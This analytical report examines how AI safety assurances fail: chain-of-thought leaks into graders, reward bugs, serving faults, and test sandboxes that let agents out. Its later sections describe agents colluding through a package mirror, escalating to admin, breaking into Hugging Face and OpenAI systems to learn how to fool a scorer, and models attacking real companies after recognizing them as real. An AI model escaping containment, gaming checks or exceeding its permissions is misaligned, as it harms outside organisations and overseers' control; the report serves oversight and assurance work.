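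Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, one per cent of 1.5% would still be 1.5 billion tokens from episodes in which the reasoning had changed the score. That may be more training, and on a smarter model, than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such pressure degrades a chain of thought. OpenAI knows the true size of the run but treats it as commercially sensitive.

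Redwood also describes a scenario that the published evidence can't rule out. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected episodes the model mentions a misaligned wish for power, and the grader penalizes the model only in those episodes. That would be 0.0015% of all episodes, or about one in 67,000. (Redwood's post gives 0.015%, apparently an arithmetic slip.) The model might learn never to mention the wish, while its reasoning otherwise stayed the same and the monitorability measure didn't change. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they consider this unlikely but could not share why.

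Redwood estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the accident taught these models to suppress such remarks. Even then, it thinks a model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. The larger loss would be of evidence, since researchers might have missed a sign of misalignment in this model, and the problem could pass to later models that learn from its output.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately trained models on their reasoning, and all but one involved more affected samples than any released model. Redwood finds the experiments compelling for the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Rare admissions of bad intent might respond to training at a different speed, and Redwood would like OpenAI to test those too.

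How convincing OpenAI's case is depends on how much one trusts the company. Redwood considers the case very reasonable if the missing details are favourable to OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" if one assumes the company chose its evidence to persuade. Outsiders usually have no way to check which assumption is right.

### Other ways to spoil a chain of thought

A developer could close every leak of this kind and still end up with reasoning that nobody should rely on. Redwood Research thinks two other causes may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, and warns against focusing too much on the accidents.

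One is spillover, where the model learns what good text looks like from a grader that receives only the final answer, and may then apply the lesson to its reasoning. Claude models also sometimes write text that resembles their reasoning in the part of the reply meant for the user, where graders are supposed to look. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models put noticeably less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do. He suspects that Anthropic's training is largely responsible, mainly through effects like spillover and secondarily through the accidents.

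The other is the inheritance of obscured reasoning from older models, whose transcripts a new model imitates early in training. Anthropic traces this back through several generations to models that did have some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. It also discloses that filters with access to the chain of thought helped select some of the transcripts for Mythos Preview. No grader scores the new model's own reasoning at this stage, but some of the reasoning it imitates has already passed a filter.

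Reasoning can also become harder to read when none of these faults is known to be the cause. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 says in its summary that the model's reasoning is denser and contains more jargon than its predecessors', and that the model doesn't always put its thoughts about being graded into words.

### How many samples an audit needs

The simplest check for a leak is to look at exactly what the grader received in a random sample of episodes. Redwood Research estimates that checking 100 samples would probably have caught the 8% error.

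If a share p of episodes has the fault, then one random episode is clean with probability 1 − p. All n episodes in a sample are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one faulty episode is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 100 samples, the formula gives 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98%, for the 8% fault and 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%, for the 0.01% fault. Setting it equal to 95% and solving for n gives roughly 3/p, or 30,000 samples for the 0.01% fault.

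| Model | Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first error found) | under 0.01% | under 1% | over 30,000 |

One person could have found the Mythos Preview error in an afternoon, but a team would have needed weeks of reading to find the first Opus 4.6 error, even though that error may have affected the model.

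By the same formula, a developer who inspects 100 random episodes and finds nothing wrong can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a fault that affects more than about 3% of episodes. In a hypothetical run of ten million episodes, about 300,000 could still be faulty.

The formula also assumes that the inspector recognizes the fault whenever she sees it. Redwood adds that someone must clearly tell her to look for exposed reasoning, since otherwise she may see it in the grader's input and think it belongs there. If she overlooks half the cases, the share she can detect drops from 8% to 4%. She would still catch the error 98% of the time with a sample of 100, but for rarer faults she would need a sample twice as large.

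There are better ways to choose the sample. Redwood suggests concentrating on especially influential parts of training, such as the end, where the first Opus 4.6 error was most common. If a fault affects 0.01% of episodes and all of them fall in the last tenth of a run, it affects 0.1% of the episodes in that tenth, so 3,000 samples from it are as good as 30,000 from the whole run. Inspecting at least one episode from every training task would also help. If a fault is in a task's code and affects every attempt at that task, one episode is enough to catch it, however rarely the task comes up. One episode per task would not reliably catch a fault that depends on what a simulated user asks for.

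Auditing before the first training run can also be difficult, because developers may not yet have a representative set of tasks to sample from. Redwood thinks an audit between models should at least have caught the error before it affected Mythos Preview.

### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood Research also proposes a test that needs no human reader. A program takes a finished episode and replaces the chain of thought with a different one, leaving the actions and final answer unchanged. The grader then scores both versions. If the grader has no access to the reasoning, changing it can't affect the score.

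Graders that are language models may give slightly different scores to the same text, so the program also has to score the unchanged episode several times to measure this variation. If a grader gives an attempt 7, 7 and 8 out of ten, then gives it a 2 when the attempt's reasoning contains a plan to cheat, the grader is evidently using the reasoning.

The program still has to come across a faulty episode to catch the fault, so the formula still applies. But a computer can check 30,000 episodes without getting tired, so it can realistically find faults as rare as the first Opus 4.6 error.

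The two methods can disagree. If a grader's input contains the reasoning but the reasoning doesn't affect its scores, inspecting the input will reveal the leak and the replacement test won't. The leak still matters because the reasoning might start to affect the scores after someone rewrites the grader's instructions. The replacement test can also miss an effect smaller than the noise, as in OpenAI's comparison of graders, and its result depends on what the replacement text contains. If only talk of seeking power affects a grader's scores, the grader will pass when the tester inserts talk of cheating.

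Redwood Research estimates that it would take a couple of person-weeks to set up a process that catches such faults fairly reliably before training. A commenter on Redwood's post called this a solved problem, since software companies routinely run automated tests on the connections between components before a release. The commenter is right about faults in those connections. For example, engineers could place a unique string in the reasoning and block the run if it turns up in the grader's input. Such a test doesn't help with spillover, because in that case the grader receives only what it should.

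### When the reward itself is wrong

A grader can receive the right input and still reward the wrong thing. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a 2019 case at OpenAI in which researchers were training a language model to write text that people liked. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, so the worst text scored best. The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write it. A second flipped sign kept the text fluent. The researchers discovered the problem only after training had finished, because they were asleep while it ran.

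The program had run without errors, but one look at the output showed that something was badly wrong. Most wrong rewards are harder to spot, because the resulting behaviour looks like success. Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. The monitor flagged about 90% of the hacks often enough for staff to treat them as a severe issue. The hacks it missed included completing only the part of a task that the grader checks, and stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepts it.

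Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite the detectable examples to make them harder to catch. With one attempt at each, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. With up to ten rounds, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic regards the second setting as unrealistic because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. But it wasn't supposed to train them against their chain of thought either, so this reassurance also depends on code that keeps the monitor separate from training.

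Errors elsewhere in the training code can distort what a model learns even if the grader is perfect. *torchtest2* gives an example from a public collection of bugs, in which a program shuffled the inputs and their labels independently, so the model was trained on inputs paired with the wrong labels.

Such errors may not be visible in the loss, the number that training tries to reduce and that engineers watch on a chart. *TTrace* (2025), which concerns training spread across many processors, gives an example in which a silent bug left the loss curve close to the correct one for many steps. Its method compares the program's intermediate results with those of a trusted reference program, which also helps to locate the fault. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, so the method includes a mathematical bound on how much difference rounding alone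 can cause.

TrainCheck, a tool that Jiang and colleagues presented in 2025, runs during training. According to *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026), it uses records of reference runs to infer rules that hold in training, then watches for violations. One such rule might be that copies of the same number on different processors stay identical.

These checks work best against new faults. Anthropic's 8% error affected several models in a row, so a tool that learned its rules from one of those runs could have treated a grader's access to the reasoning as normal. A person has to write the rule that graders must not receive the reasoning, and Anthropic had apparently not yet decided on that rule for Opus 4.

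## Checking that the model served is the model that was tested

A trained model is a set of weights that needs other software to run. Safety tests evaluate the weights and that software together, as they were on the day of the test. Engineers keep changing the software afterward, so a later fault in it can change how the model behaves even if the weights stay the same.

### From a question to an answer

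Engineers call it "serving" when they run a model for users. Each request takes the following path:

- An application (for an agent, the harness) puts the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions, before the user's message. It may add earlier messages, files or search results.
- A router sends the input to one of many servers.
- Numerical code on the server combines the input with the weights and calculates a probability for every possible next token.
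- A sampler picks one of the likelier tokens. The server adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

Some developers also put classifiers around the model. Anthropic uses them to block dangerous requests in real time, though it exempts some users.

A fault in any of these steps can look like a change in the model. Suppose someone asks for help with a crime, and the most probable next token is the start of a refusal. If the sampler drops that token by mistake, the model may begin with "Sure" and continue from there. Anyone who tested the same weights with a working sampler would have recorded a refusal.

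Developers know that the system they test can differ from the one they serve. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) warns that the production model's scores may vary slightly with system updates, final parameters, the system prompt and other factors, and the *GPT-4.5 System Card* repeats the warning. Some of the o1 tests used a near-final version. According to *Scope of testing*, a copy of part of the o1 card, OpenAI made small improvements after that version and judged that the earlier results still applied. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi complained that the card was largely not testing o1.

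After release, one model name can refer to several versions. In *GPT-5.3 Instant*, OpenAI compares the new model with the latest versions of older ones and warns that the older models' scores may differ from those published at launch. These caveats are honest, but when OpenAI says that scores may differ "slightly", it is predicting the effect of changes that nobody has made yet.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

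In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the company's serving software.

| Fault | Claude models | Share of requests | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | August 5 | Fix began September 4, reached all platforms by September 18 |
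| Servers produced nonsensical tokens | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | August 25 | August 28 for Opus, September 2 for Sonnet |
| Sampler lost the likeliest token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both) | September 4 for Haiku, September 12 for Opus 3 |

The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On August 29 engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic over servers, and unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", so a user who landed on a wrong server was likely to stay there, while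 other users saw nothing unusual. On Google's cloud platform, the fault affected fewer than one request in 250,000, so a tester there would almost certainly have missed it.

The nonsensical tokens came from misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

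The sampling fault traces back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that their TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token and added a workaround. The token could be dropped because parts of the calculation rounded numbers to different precision, and so could produce different results for which token was most probable. In August 2025 the engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which seemed no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug affected a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). Whether the fault appeared could depend on which operations ran just before or after, and even on whether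 an engineer had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, makes spot checks, and releases changes to a small group first. These checks missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

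Random variation in benchmark scores can hide misrouted requests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a healthy model answers 80% of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, and a misrouted request has only a 40% chance of a correct answer. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.008 × 40, or about 0.3 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. Testers would need more than 60,000 questions for the drop to reach twice the typical random variation. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the score drops by 6.4 points, which is hard to miss in a test that goes through the production router but doesn't show up in one that contacts a correctly configured server directly.

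Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers had complaints but often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce the fault. Those limits protect users, and loosening them would do more harm than good. A developer can avoid some of the conflict between privacy and diagnosis by sending its own test questions through the production system, since these contain no private conversations.

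The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look random. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. The routing fault was 30 days old when Anthropic began to deploy the fix. The company's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not list Opus 3 among the affected models until September 12.

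Anthropic then switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens, added tests for unexpected characters, and developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It said it would also run quality evaluations continuously on production systems and build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

### The same problem in the application

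Claude Code got worse again in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes to the application and related products. The API, which programs use to send requests to the model, was unaffected, so a test that sent questions straight to the API would not have detected the problem.

One change deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning, and Anthropic reversed it after complaints. Another was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made the application keep deleting reasoning on every later turn. As the agent continued working, it had less and less record of why it had chosen its course, and users found it forgetful. Anyone who had evaluated the agent with its reasoning intact had, in effect, tested a different agent.

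This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and employees' use of the product. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside Anthropic, made it harder to reproduce. The company took more than a week to find the cause.

The remaining change was a new line in the system prompt that told the model to keep its text short. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After the release, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. It removed the line four days after adding it. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, test the effect of each line, and have more employees use exactly the version that customers get.

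### Grok's instructions

The clearest cases of changed instructions come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who had asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary.

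xAI attributed this to an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company said someone had instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, circumventing its review of prompt changes. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI didn't explain how the person had been able to do this or why nobody noticed at first. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

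The company promised to publish its system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), engineers updated code upstream of the model at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7. The update restored old instructions for Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and ran experiments to find the lines responsible. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

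Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, later told members of Congress that the company had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. Jewish Insider reports that she said the fault was in the bot's "integration layer" on X and did not affect other services using the model. If she is right, tests of the model through those other services would have missed the fault.

This explanation may be incomplete. PolitiFact notes that over the July 4 weekend, xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to encourage politically incorrect claims. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces a July 12 post in which Musk complained about "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The explanations are compatible, because an instruction to mirror users may do more damage with some models than with others.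 xAI could help settle the question by publishing how the same weights behaved with and without the old instructions.

xAI removed the old code, restructured the system, published the new prompt and added tests before release. But in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the blogger Simon Willison observed that a line xAI blamed for the July incident did not appear in the history of its published prompts. Anyone relying on that history would have reviewed the wrong instructions.

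Even a correct prompt doesn't determine the model's whole input, which can also include web search results. Soon afterwards, users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, according to an xAI post quoted by Willison (2025). No faulty update had caused this, and xAI responded by editing the prompts again.

### How far these cases go

In these incidents, unintended behaviour reached users after tests had missed it, but people did not lose control of a model. Staff could still roll back the changes or switch off the bot, and no model exploited a fault or resisted the repair. In its reports, Anthropic discussed quality and didn't claim that any safety result had changed. Grok's July incident is stronger evidence that a fault outside the weights can undo safe behaviour, though that evidence comes largely from xAI's own account.

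Users also played a large part in finding these faults. They readily complain about Thai characters or praise of Hitler, but they probably wouldn't notice if an agent became slightly more willing to exceed its permissions. An agent that works only inside a company also has far fewer people watching it.

### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor needs a record that ties each evaluation to a build, meaning an exact version of the software and its settings. Without it, nobody can tell whether the published results still describe the product. For a served model, the record should identify the weights, chip type, numerical code, compiler, sampler settings, application, system prompt and active classifiers. Engineers can identify each file by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file does. The assessor can then compare the record with what is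 running today. If something differs, the developer should be able to name the test that showed the difference was harmless.

Matching records would not have exposed a compiler bug that appeared or disappeared depending on batch size, so the developer also has to repeat its tests on the production path, using the same application and router as customers, on every platform and under normal load. It should open many separate sessions, because sticky routing may send a thousand questions from one session to the same group of servers. The tests should include safety questions as well as measures of quality. The "Production Benchmarks" in OpenAI's *GPT-5* use conversations representative of production data, but even realistic conversations can't reveal a production fault if the test runs on other servers.

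Engineers can make these tests more sensitive by comparing token probabilities with those from a slower, trusted implementation, much as TTrace does for training. Anthropic's example code for the compiler bug gave correct results on ordinary processors, so engineers could detect the error by comparing results, without waiting for a benchmark score to fall.

Each way of accessing the model needs its own test. For example, tests on Anthropic's public product would not have revealed that bioweapon filters were off for the roughly 50,000 people who, according to The Next Web, had access through the company's human feedback platforms.

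For prompt changes, the assessor should ask whether the production system rejects a prompt that a second person hasn't approved. A written rule is not enough, as xAI's May incident showed. The review also has to cover code that can insert instructions, because a code update introduced the harmful lines in July. A program could capture the complete input just before it reaches the model and flag any instruction missing from the approved version. Willison suggests that xAI automatically update its public prompts whenever it deploys new ones. Urgent fixes need the same review and a repeat of the safety tests, because editing a prompt to stop one kind of bad answer can easily cause another.

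## Checking that test environments contain the model

Some tests should run entirely outside the production path that serves customers. To find out whether a model can break into computers, a developer has to let it try, usually without the filters applied to customers' requests. The sandbox then has to keep the model from reaching outside systems. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests of this kind. OpenAI's agents forced their way out of the sandbox. In the other cases described here, someone had left the sandbox connected to the internet.

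### Why a sandbox usually has a way out

A sandbox is meant to keep an agent from reading or changing anything else on the machine it runs on, and to keep that machine from reaching other machines. The surest way to isolate the machine from others is to disconnect it from the network, but developers seldom do this because the tasks need things from outside. A programming task often starts with installing packages, which are ready-made code that other people publish online. Without them, the test would measure how well a model programs under conditions that few programmers face.

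A common compromise is a package mirror, an internal service that fetches packages from the internet and hands them to the sandboxes. The agents can connect only to the mirror, so the sandbox has no direct internet access. But the mirror does have access, so containment depends on it fetching packages and doing nothing else. By Anderson's reasoning, the mirror belongs to the trusted computing base and has to be as hard to subvert as the sandbox. Most mirrors are large commercial programs normally used by a company's own programmers, who rarely attack them.

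As a quick check, a small program inside the sandbox can try to open an outside web page and stop the test if the page loads. This would catch a connection someone forgot to turn off, but not a path through the mirror, because finding that path takes a determined attacker.

### OpenAI's design, and what agents did with it

OpenAI describes its test environment in its technical report on the July incident. Each run got its own container, an isolated space for one job on a machine that may host many. The container had a command line, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI set network limits separately from the container, and they varied by task. Some jobs were supposed to have no internet access, while others could read web pages through a second service with central rules. Packages came from a mirror, a third-party product that OpenAI ran on its own machines.

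Many jobs logged in to the mirror with the same credential, which is convenient and harmless as long as the jobs only download packages. But it also let agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another find what others had left there. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on the mirror, at first to ask for missing files. They didn't need to exploit a vulnerability to do this.

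The agents were looking for files because some of their tasks were broken. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online documents the agent couldn't open. The agent kept trying and eventually tried to make the mirror fetch the documents, but failed. By May 26, other agents had succeeded by using a flaw that let them make the mirror send requests on their behalf.

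In late June, agents in a cybersecurity test found a previously unknown flaw in how the mirror checked credentials and used it to make themselves administrators of the mirror. Their heavy use knocked the mirror offline on July 4. OpenAI discovered the break-in, rebuilt the mirror, stopped giving new jobs the shared credential, blocked the flaw and reported it to the vendor. The rebuilt mirror came online early on July 6, and the tests resumed on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the open internet through the mirror again.

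### Into Hugging Face and into OpenAI

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to use that particular flaw to retrieve a secret string, the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. Many of these are probably impossible, because a real flaw may give an attacker nothing useful. The 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one.

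OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. With that many agents, behaviour that is rare in any one of them is likely to occur somewhere. For example, if 20,000 agents each had a hypothetical one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. An average of two would get out if the agents were isolated from each other, but if they could leave each other notes, one agent's discovery could let out hundreds.

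On July 9 two agents separately took full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them tried to reach the internet from there, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection as designed. But the controls had to allow traffic to the mirror, and the agent then got out through it.

Outside the test environment, agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on public pages. They combined these with flaws in the software that Hugging Face uses to process datasets. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read some private data. They went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. An agent also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source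 code, but the change never went live.

The agents' access to OpenAI's own systems matters at least as much for oversight as the attack on Hugging Face, in which it played no part. On July 9, agents swapped a trusted test program in the mirror's storage for their own version. Any test machine OpenAI started from that copy would have run the agents' code. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

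On July 19, agents used a publicly known flaw in an operating system to break out of one of the mirror's containers and move through connected machines. The same day, agents running a different internal model found signing keys and tools that earlier agents had left in a part of the mirror's storage that required no login. They used these to become administrators again, take control of a cluster of machines and obtain login tokens for the service that stores secrets such as passwords. They also opened routes that could have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

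Several kinds of weakness contributed:

| Weakness | Kind | What would have removed it |
|---|---|---|
| One login to the mirror for many supposedly isolated jobs | Design flaw, no bug required | Separate logins and separate storage for each job |
| Unknown flaws in the mirror software | Zero-days | Nothing reliably, though a smaller service would probably have fewer |
| Known flaw in an operating system | Vulnerability | A prompt update, if one was available |
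| Stolen keys and tools that agents could read without a login | Misconfiguration | Requiring a login for that storage |
| Credentials exposed on public pages | Procedural failure by outsiders | Nothing OpenAI could do |

The agents got out in July by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability, but calling the incident a zero-day attack can suggest that nobody could have done anything. Several of the other weaknesses were ordinary, and they made the damage easier to do.

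### What the agents were after

The best outside evidence is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members worked at OpenAI with Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the mirror, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

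The agents apparently broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool a check that OpenAI didn't have. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they wrote in their chains of thought that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find records of other test runs on Hugging Face that would show them how the scorer worked.

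OpenAI's report describes the motive more simply, as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks understanding the scorer mattered more than stealing answers. A developer can help by keeping answers off the internet if agents are looking for them, but if agents want to know how they will be judged, any system that might hold a clue becomes a target, and nobody can list those systems in advance.

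The agents knew they were out of bounds. Their instructions allowed only the specified flaw, and METR reports that they recognized the attack as unethical but joined anyway because it might help the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Agents usually found the board by looking for a way to cheat, so this rate may not hold for all the agents. Most of the tens of thousands never appeared on the board, and nobody knows how many of those would have refused.

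METR reports several limits on its investigation. The investigators had six days on site. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information, though METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The investigation did not cover the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, all of them small tests as far as METR could tell.

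The counts of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable, but the motive is an interpretation of what the agents wrote. They wrote very openly about deceiving the scorer, which is some reason to believe the rest of their reasoning.

### Tests that were open to the internet

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, reports that in six runs a model had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations. The earliest incident was in April. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by publication hadn't noticed the break-ins.

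All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information, called the flag. The contractor Irregular supplied the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. The prompt did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

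The fictional company in one exercise had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized that the system was real but continued. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

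Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry to get the fictional company to install it. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and Claude used credentials taken from it to get further into that company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then dismissed that concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

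In the third case, an internal research model couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later identified the machine as unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

Anthropic calls the cause both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with its partner, and both descriptions may be right. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites an unnamed source who said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. On this account, each side had a different idea of what the environment was supposed to do, so a technician could have checked every setting against one side's specification without finding an error.

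Meta confirmed a similar incident on August 5. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation". The model then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to CTV News. Citing unnamed sources, Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the other company's internal systems. Meta did not say in its statement what the model had been told or whether it recognized that the target was real.

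In May, Gemini broke into three companies during an exercise run by Irregular, in which the fictional company again shared its name with a real one. Google confirmed the break-ins only on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials found in a public repository in the other two. Sabin reports that Gemini stopped once it recognized that the companies were real. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with the testing partner on changes to its process.

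ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it hadn't needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a generous description, since the test environment failed to contain the model, which guessed its way into a stranger's system. Gemini's own judgment seems to have limited the damage, but the environment should have made that judgment unnecessary. ETV Bharat also says that Claude, unlike Gemini, didn't stop, but one of Anthropic's three models did stop.

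In *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Moon (2026) likewise attributes the incident to the testing partner's misconfiguration. The word "escaped" makes the incident sound more like OpenAI's case than it was, since Gemini used a connection that was already there.

Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues lay behind the incidents at the different AI companies, and that it had since fixed all known issues on its end. This was a common-cause failure across companies. Anthropic, Meta and Google compete with each other and build their models separately, but a misunderstanding about one contractor's environments was enough to expose all three. A reader who sees that several developers have passed the same outside firm's tests should bear in mind that the tests may share their faults. (Contractors aren't the only place where such things happen.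 The UK AI Security Institute has reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own cyber tests.)

### Two questions about each case

People disagree about whether these were failures of engineering or of alignment. For each case, it helps to ask separately whether a sound environment would have prevented it and whether a model that stayed within its limits would have.

| Case | Sound environment? | Model that respected its limits? |
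|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, but it would have had to withstand unknown flaws in the mirror | Yes, since the instructions ruled out other methods |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Yes | It would have stopped sooner, perhaps after the first break-in |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Yes | Probably, since it had considered early on that the attack might be real |
| Anthropic, research model | Yes | Probably not, since it stopped only when it recognized the target as real |
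| Meta | Yes, on Meta's account | Unknown |
| Google | Yes | Probably not, for the same reason as Anthropic's research model |

The first column is easy to fill in, because a sound environment is by definition one that contains the model. How hard it would have been to build such an environment varies by case. For the Irregular tests, both sides needed to agree that the internet should be off, and someone needed to check before the run. OpenAI needed either a mirror without exploitable flaws, which may not exist, or a second barrier that would hold when the mirror failed.

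The second column depends on what counts as a limit. Anthropic's prompt never told Claude which systems it could attack, so on a narrow reading Claude had no such limit to break. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had made the scope clear. On a stricter reading, an agent that has learned it is offline and then finds itself online should conclude that someone has made a mistake, and should ask before attacking anything. Human security testers normally work from an agreed list of systems for this reason. Every model whose behaviour is known fell short of the stricter standard, including the two that stopped. Anthropic says its research model went further than the company would want.

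### The case for engineering

Anthropic judges its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models did what the exercise required, and mostly acted on a false belief that came from the prompt. Anthropic's judgment is convincing for the research model but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that the target was real.

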